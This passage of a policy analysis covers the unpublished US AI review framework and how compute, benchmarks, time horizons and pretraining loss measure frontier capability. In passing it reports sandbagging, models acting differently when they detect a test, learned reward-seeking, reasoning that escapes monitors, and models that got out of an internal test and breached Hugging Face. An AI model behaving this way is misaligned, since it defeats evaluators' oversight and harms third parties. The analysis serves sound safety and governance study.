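| List of participating developers | Unpublished | Officials |
| Trusted partners and how to become one | Unpublished | Officials and, at least in part, the developers who help choose them |

When Axios asked about publication, the White House official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require publication. Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still evolving, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

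The second reason is weak because an agency can revise a document after publishing it. The first reason applies much more to the tests than to the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. It did not ask for the classified tests or threshold. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The group sued on 1 September. The framework was still unpublished on 10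 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages, but it had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two officials involved, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government then reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the lawsuit. In early November, the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

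### What a secret threshold gains and costs

Secrecy makes most sense for the tests themselves. A developer that knew the exact hacking tasks could train a model to do badly on them while keeping the same skills on other tasks. It could also keep a model just below the threshold, as a developer can with a compute threshold. Published tasks might show foreign hackers what the NSA can detect.

But the government could keep the tests secret and still describe the threshold. OpenAI's published definition of "Critical" hacking ability describes what a model must be able to do but includes no test questions. With a similar description from the NSA, developers would know roughly how close their models are to the threshold.

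Secrecy also achieves less in a voluntary scheme than it would in a mandatory one. A developer that wants to avoid review can decline to submit its model, so it doesn't need to train around a hidden test. Developers that do submit models gradually learn where the threshold is. Suppose a company has its own hacking test, on which one model scores 40% and the next scores 55%. If the NSA designates only the second, the company can infer that the threshold probably lies between those scores.

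A newcomer has no such history. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Foreign developers may also be reluctant to take part because, as Ropes & Gray notes, handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in their home countries.

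Developers also find it hard to plan around a classified threshold. A company can estimate months ahead whether a model will cross the EU's compute threshold, but it may not know whether the model is a covered frontier model under the US order until the NSA tells it. Asking early would help, but officials have encouraged companies to bring models that are nearly finished. If a company learns on 10 September that a model due to reach partners on 20 September is covered, either the government gets ten days with the model or the company postpones the launch.

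The main problem for outsiders is that they can't detect mistakes. If the NSA set the threshold too high, the public might learn of it only after someone had misused a model. If the agency treated two equally capable models differently, neither developer could easily prove it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review actions they can't identify. The public also has less evidence because officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

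### What the design leaves out

The benchmark tests only cyber capability. Bearman argues that coverage should also depend on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on the ability to automate AI research. Under the order's test, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not be covered if it were poor at hacking.

This matters most for specialised models, because a general-purpose model that leads in one field is often strong in others. The leaked phrase "national security risk" might cover biology, but nobody outside the process can tell without a definition.

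Internal use is a more serious gap, because the order schedules reviews by release date. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the IAPS response, notes that companies never release some models, and he wants the NSA to test powerful internal models whatever the company plans to do with them. For example, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and breached Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July. A review that begins at most 30 days before release can easily come too late to prevent such an incident.

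The reported limits on employees' access are unusual because they restrict internal use directly. But they apply only during the review, so employees could use a model freely for months beforehand. The final framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios.

The framework also excludes open models, for which review before release is arguably most valuable because nobody can recall their weights afterwards. According to the Daily Signal, officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open models. That could bring in American developers such as Nvidia, but a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over Chinese ones. Nolan reports that some open-source developers don't welcome their exemption because they worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

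### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would leave the benchmark classified. It objects mainly that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch errors.

It would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. They don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no financial stake in whether a model is covered. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

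The proposal would add time and cost, but also testing capacity. Bearman doubts that government evaluators alone can keep up with the pace of new models, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds. The assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. They would probably be good at finding badly designed tests but less good at resisting political pressure over a particular company. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further and use a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to move oversight to a civilian agency.

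The Federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted-partner status, based on the function an organisation performs. This seems worth doing even if the rest of the scheme stays as it is. The criteria need not reveal anything about the NSA's tests, and a hospital or water company could then find out whether it qualifies for early access.

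## How well compute, tests and training loss measure capability

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). California and New York laws treat a model as a frontier model only above that amount, so their definitions exclude these models. The alternatives to compute are test scores and training loss, which are also imperfect measures of capability.

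### Frontier models below the threshold

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute and that many of the models used far less than 10^26. His figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it isn't low because that compute was left out. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. A threshold at that level therefore misses some frontier models, though it may still catch the strongest ones.

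McCandlish also said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible because it would increase regulation of Anthropic itself.

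Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold based on one model's training does not cover most of the experiments.

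### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute C needed for a fixed ability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would become cheaper as follows. The last column assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed and renting for two dollars an hour.

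| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for the ability falls from 10^26 to the EU's threshold of 10^25 in ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. It would take 25 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, and 12 months if it improved tenfold.

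The later rows are probably too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who shrinks a training run loses part of such a gain. But McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could make efficiency improve faster than it has so far.

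Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as efficiency improves, and within a few years it would cover universities and small start-ups. If the aim is to pick out the few companies with the largest training runs, the threshold has to rise as those companies buy more chips. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants 10^25 for large developers, which is lower than California's current 10^26.

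### Compute as a first filter

Like most defenders of compute thresholds, Koessler and colleagues want to use compute only as a first filter before better tests. According to *Beyond Training*, Pistillo and colleagues also support thresholds as a practical tool, but only alongside capability evaluations and monitoring after launch.

Hooker is more critical of compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* summarises her view as being that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that risk does not always rise with compute. She also objects that thresholds do not account for what developers do to improve a model's performance once it is running. Watson, another critic, would replace compute with a weighted combination of several factors that drive capability.

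Some of what these critics describe happens entirely after training. A model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent when someone gives it tools, a lasting memory and a program that runs it in a loop. Much of the ability then lies in the surrounding software, which adds nothing to the total training compute. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds remain useful for finding models that may be highly capable, but cannot govern what happens to a model after training.

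The main dispute is over how many dangerous models such a filter misses. Those models may never be tested, so the misses are hard to count. Kaplan's disclosure is strong evidence that 10^26 is now too high for a first filter. A threshold of 10^25 probably still works, but perhaps not for long. If a frontier model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train this year, the sixfold-a-year estimate implies that a developer could match it with fewer than 10^25 about 11 months later.

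### Tests depend on how hard the testers try

A capability evaluation avoids these problems by measuring what a model can do, but the score depends on the test conditions. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time when evaluators ask it to break into a program, giving it one attempt and no way to run the program. An attacker would let it try again, and over 20 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. An attacker would also let the model run the program and read the error messages, which would probably raise the success rate of each attempt.

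Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may make the same mistake about a program every time, so the true figure for a difficult target might be well below 88%. But 10% and 88% could both describe the same model, and a 50% capability threshold would lie between them.

Evaluators call this problem incomplete elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) deals with it by making separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. The high forecasts assume that someone has optimised the model's tools, prompts and surrounding software. A rule based on test scores needs to specify these too, or a developer can stay below the threshold by testing half-heartedly. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

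### Tests run out of hard questions

Even a well-run test stops being informative once models can do nearly everything in it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting the results.

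METR tried to avoid this ceiling by measuring difficulty in human time. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted, and records how long the people took. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

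Here h is the time horizon and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

To estimate h well, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the tests contain few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to guess how long a person would take. If a law had set a capability threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

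The choice of analysis matters more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) then tested how much the results depended on the measure of how long tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

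So METR's tests are much better at showing how fast models are improving than at showing whether a model has reached a given level, which is what a capability threshold requires. Even the trend needs careful interpretation, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found this by re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

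### METR's November update

METR published a larger set of tests on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The post covers publicly available models and focuses on skills that would help to automate AI research.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two kinds of task that METR added. Some would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are open-ended and call for judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did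 worse than people.

Progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. Cotra estimates an average of slightly under two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025, so the four-month figure presumably describes the more recent trend. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference in progress between the two kinds of task, because developers can easily reward a model for writing a program that runs, but not for choosing a good research topic.

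The new tasks let METR measure more capable models, but preparing them is slow. Having three people attempt each of 40 new 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work, well over two years for one person, and a new generation of models could appear before the tests were ready. Open-ended tasks also need human graders. Whether a model crossed a legal threshold based on such tasks would depend on the graders' judgment, which a developer could reasonably dispute.

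### One score from many benchmarks

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks, so it can continue after any one of them has run out of room. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which builds on the work of Ho and colleagues. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. A common form of the method gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a:

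expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a benchmark's difficulty (b) should score 50%. The slope (a) sets how steeply scores rise with ability. If a is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one two units above should score 88%. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the known results together.

The models do not all need to take the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their shared results on B allow the two to be compared. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, lists this tolerance for missing data among the index's main advantages. The scale is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more ability than a score of 100.

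Anthropic has adapted the index for internal use. Its version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect the two sets, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the *Epoch AI* page of the same notes. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the private benchmarks.

The private version covers models that outsiders cannot test. In November Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. METR's update dealt with public models, so it could not have included the internal one. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all.

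An index is a poor trigger for any specific danger, because a model can have one dangerous skill and still have a low average score. It is more useful for general questions, such as whether a new model differs enough from the last one to need a full set of tests.

### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Loss and log-perplexity are therefore the same number, and lower values mean better predictions.

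Evaluators measure loss on text the model did not see in training. OpenAI used its own code as the test text. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.47 for GPT-4o to 2.08 for the unreleased model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text very well, and that later training mainly puts that intelligence to use. If so, the loss at the end of pretraining should give early warning of new abilities, including ones that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, which gives them time to prepare. Loss also has no obvious ceiling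 like the one MMLU scores reached.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

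He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI is close to that range. Its loss has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). At that rate, a developer at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Davidmanheim (2026) records in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI employees quickly said the company wasn't making a specific proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, set out four difficulties that Pachocki himself had listed. Losses are hard to compare between companies, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger, the measure doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows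 the lowest loss a model could reach.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but he thinks it would work badly as a limit on its own, mainly because it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports these figures from his post:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own text | Anthropic's capability index |
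|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

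The important comparison in Anthropic's index is between two OpenAI models, both of which Anthropic tested in their public versions, so there is less reason to suspect bias in favour of its own models. The three Claude models show the same pattern. A more serious concern is that the index may overstate o3's lead in general ability, because benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning also helps most. This bias matters little to a regulator worried about hacking, because an attack either works or doesn't.

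OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A trigger based on loss would have registered almost nothing while models learned to reason step by step.

Loss has become more informative since then because pretraining has started to improve quickly again. But the index has not sped up to match, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, so a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain on the index.

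### Whether a limit would make models safer

Kaplan also worries that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in one of them can teach a model to seek reward instead of doing what its developers wanted, and more training strengthens the habit.

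As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated tests of bad behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. He rightly calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was in a test, and four models from one company are too few to support a firm conclusion.

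However, OpenAI has evidence that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The case for a limit on loss alone depends heavily on which effect is larger, and neither company has shown this.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to build an AI that outperforms the best human researchers through later training alone, without breaking the limit.

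### Tokens, gaming and unused progress

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, so that its total loss is 9 for each. If one company splits the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 18, their average losses are 0.75 and 0.50, even though the models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing average losses directly would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit.

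A fairly easy solution to this problem is to divide the total loss by the number of characters. The companies would also need to use the same text. At present each uses its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared dataset without much difficulty. The third party would have to keep the text secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

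Loss figures can mislead even when they all come from one company. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its loss chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens would raise the average loss and could hide some progress between those models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text on which to measure loss.

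Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that gives every letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it appears very weak. An auditor would spot that at once, but a developer could more subtly make a model with a loss of 0.70 give one token in a hundred a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens would have a loss of 20.7, raising the average to 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7, or 0.90. A model at the edge of Pachocki's range would then look about as weak as GPT-4o.

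A company could also raise its loss without clearly cheating, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of the run or by training the model to predict several tokens at once. Kaplan argues that this would do the company almost no harm, because nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss, whereas to score lower on a capability index it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. The claim about the index seems right for a released model but is less convincing for an internal one, which a company could test with poor tools while giving its own researchers good ones.

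Davidmanheim thinks training loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. Auditors with enough access could read the training code, or give the model a little extra training to see whether hidden ability returns. For loss to work as a legal trigger, a regulator would need that access before the developer started the next stage of training.

A limit on loss also leaves companies free to keep improving their methods. If they held their loss steady for a year while efficiency improved sixfold, the first run after the limit ended would achieve as much as a run with six times the compute does today. Someone could steal the new methods in the meantime, or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that rules should restrict AI research itself, with caps on the compute companies can use for it. Larsen and colleagues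 share the concern but would still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party ran it. They think the sudden progress afterwards does net harm only if it outweighs the time gained, and that developers could lift the limit gradually.

### The measures compared

Kaplan would keep training loss as an early warning and add a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would let them test models before any release. Using different measures at different stages is sensible because the earliest ones are the least informative about what a model can do.

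| Measure | When it is available | Who can check it | What it misses | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate before training; exactly at the end | Mainly the developer; cloud providers see part of it | Better algorithms, added tools, extra computation per answer | Leave out some of the work, or stop just below the threshold |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Once there is a version to test | Anyone with access, expertise and good test tasks | Abilities outside the test, and ones the testers fail to draw out | Test with poor tools or few attempts; train the model to do badly |
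| Time horizon | For public models, sometimes well after release | METR, or others with its tasks | Tasks longer than those in the set; much work that needs judgement | Withhold tools to lower it; train on similar tasks to raise it |
| Capability index | After training, once there are enough benchmark results | Anyone, if the benchmarks are public; otherwise the company | One dangerous skill in an otherwise ordinary model | Choose favourable benchmarks, or test a weakened version |
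| Pretraining loss | During and after pretraining, before reinforcement learning | An auditor with the pretrained model and unseen text | Reinforcement learning, added tools, extra computation per answer | Make a few tokens very unlikely, or change the training objective |

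## Sudden jumps in capability

A company that tests its models in January and July has to guess what they can do in the months between. A threshold set slightly below the dangerous level leaves enough room for six months of slow improvement, but a model that improves quickly can pass both the threshold and the dangerous level before the next test. A jump is a gain in capability that arrives faster than a rule's checks and safety margin allow for, so the same gain could be a jump under yearly tests but not under monthly ones.

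In some jumps, a new generation of models improves at almost everything. Others happen in one field, and an average over many benchmarks can hide them. When OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the model had not managed a complete attack on a browser by itself. On 6 August, 41 days later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking.

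Late testing can also create the appearance of a jump. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone could already download. Researchers at Epoch AI had it study security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it worked out from the fixes how to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attack pages it built could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. People learned more about what GLM 5.3 could do without the model itself having improved.

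Evaluators can tell a real jump in capability from one that only appears because of late testing by running older models under the same new conditions. Anthropic did this in June with Amazon's findings about Fable 5. A government that thinks a new model has crossed a capability threshold should probably do the same before acting.

### The size of the Mythos Preview jump

Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of a general jump in capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 7 April, describes a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview scored about 161 (both read from the company's chart). Anthropic's models therefore gained about eight points in two months, an increase that had previously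 taken about six months.

The rate of growth is much less certain than the gain. Anthropic estimated the rate by fitting one line to models before a breakpoint and another to those after it. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

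The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. A straight line between the approximate scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview rises by only about 48 points a year, so the fitted line presumably starts below Opus 4.6's actual score. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, that straight line would have risen by about 32 points a year.

Later models suggest a slower rate. Claude Opus 4.7, from a smaller family of models, came out nine days after the announcement and was back on the old trend. By autumn, the trend in METR's chart of Anthropic's models was about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), very close to the lower of Anthropic's two estimates. dprkay, a pseudonymous forum writer, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. Mythos Preview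 was probably a step up as well as part of a faster trend.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from AI. It said it did not know whether the faster growth would continue, and it did not publish the details of the gains, which it called "research-sensitive". Without those details, a regulator in April could not have judged whether to expect another jump of the same size.

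### Tests for a wider acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to older models and checking how well it predicted newer ones. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models had a one-time gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

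The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for such tight conditions. Alternatively, there may be too little data to detect an acceleration, since the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check whether a hacking attempt worked, so a regulator should probably assume that the acceleration applies to hacking too. There is less reason to assume this for skills such as planning a laboratory experiment.

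In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, after which the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, which was five points above the previous record and also above the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

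METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to a single company. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

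The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread that was still active after METR's report. In this account, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. The frontier as a whole would then have sped up only once.

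If nostalgebraist is right, there is less reason to expect the frontier to keep accelerating. But regulators would still have reason to worry, because rules apply to individual developers. If a company's models start improving twice as fast, its scheduled tests may become too infrequent, even if the company is only catching up with a rival. Other companies that are still behind could speed up in the same way later.

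### The acceleration in pretraining loss

The decline in OpenAI's pretraining loss has accelerated even more sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to 13 OpenAI models, with a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The factor of seven is uncertain because few of the 13 models come after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

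Part of the break may come from delayed progress arriving all at once. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

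Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. According to Techkoll, METR suggested in a research note of 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI may therefore have replaced one source of progress with another, and a rule based only on loss would have recorded a jump in 2026 even though users of its models did not experience one.

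At its pace before February, OpenAI would have needed about 17 months to get from its November loss of 0.732 to 0.70, where Pachocki's range for further transformative abilities begins. At its recent pace, it needs about two and a half months. A regulator who had scheduled checks using the older trend could easily have missed the whole range.

### How much margin a rule needs

A simple formula gives the minimum safety margin:

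margin = growth rate × time between checks

The margin is the distance between the threshold that triggers a response and the level that would be dangerous. In points on Anthropic's index, it comes to:

| Growth rate | 30 days between checks | Six weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.7 a year, the trend before Mythos Preview | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 28.8 a year, the lower estimate after it | 2.4 | 3.3 | 14 |
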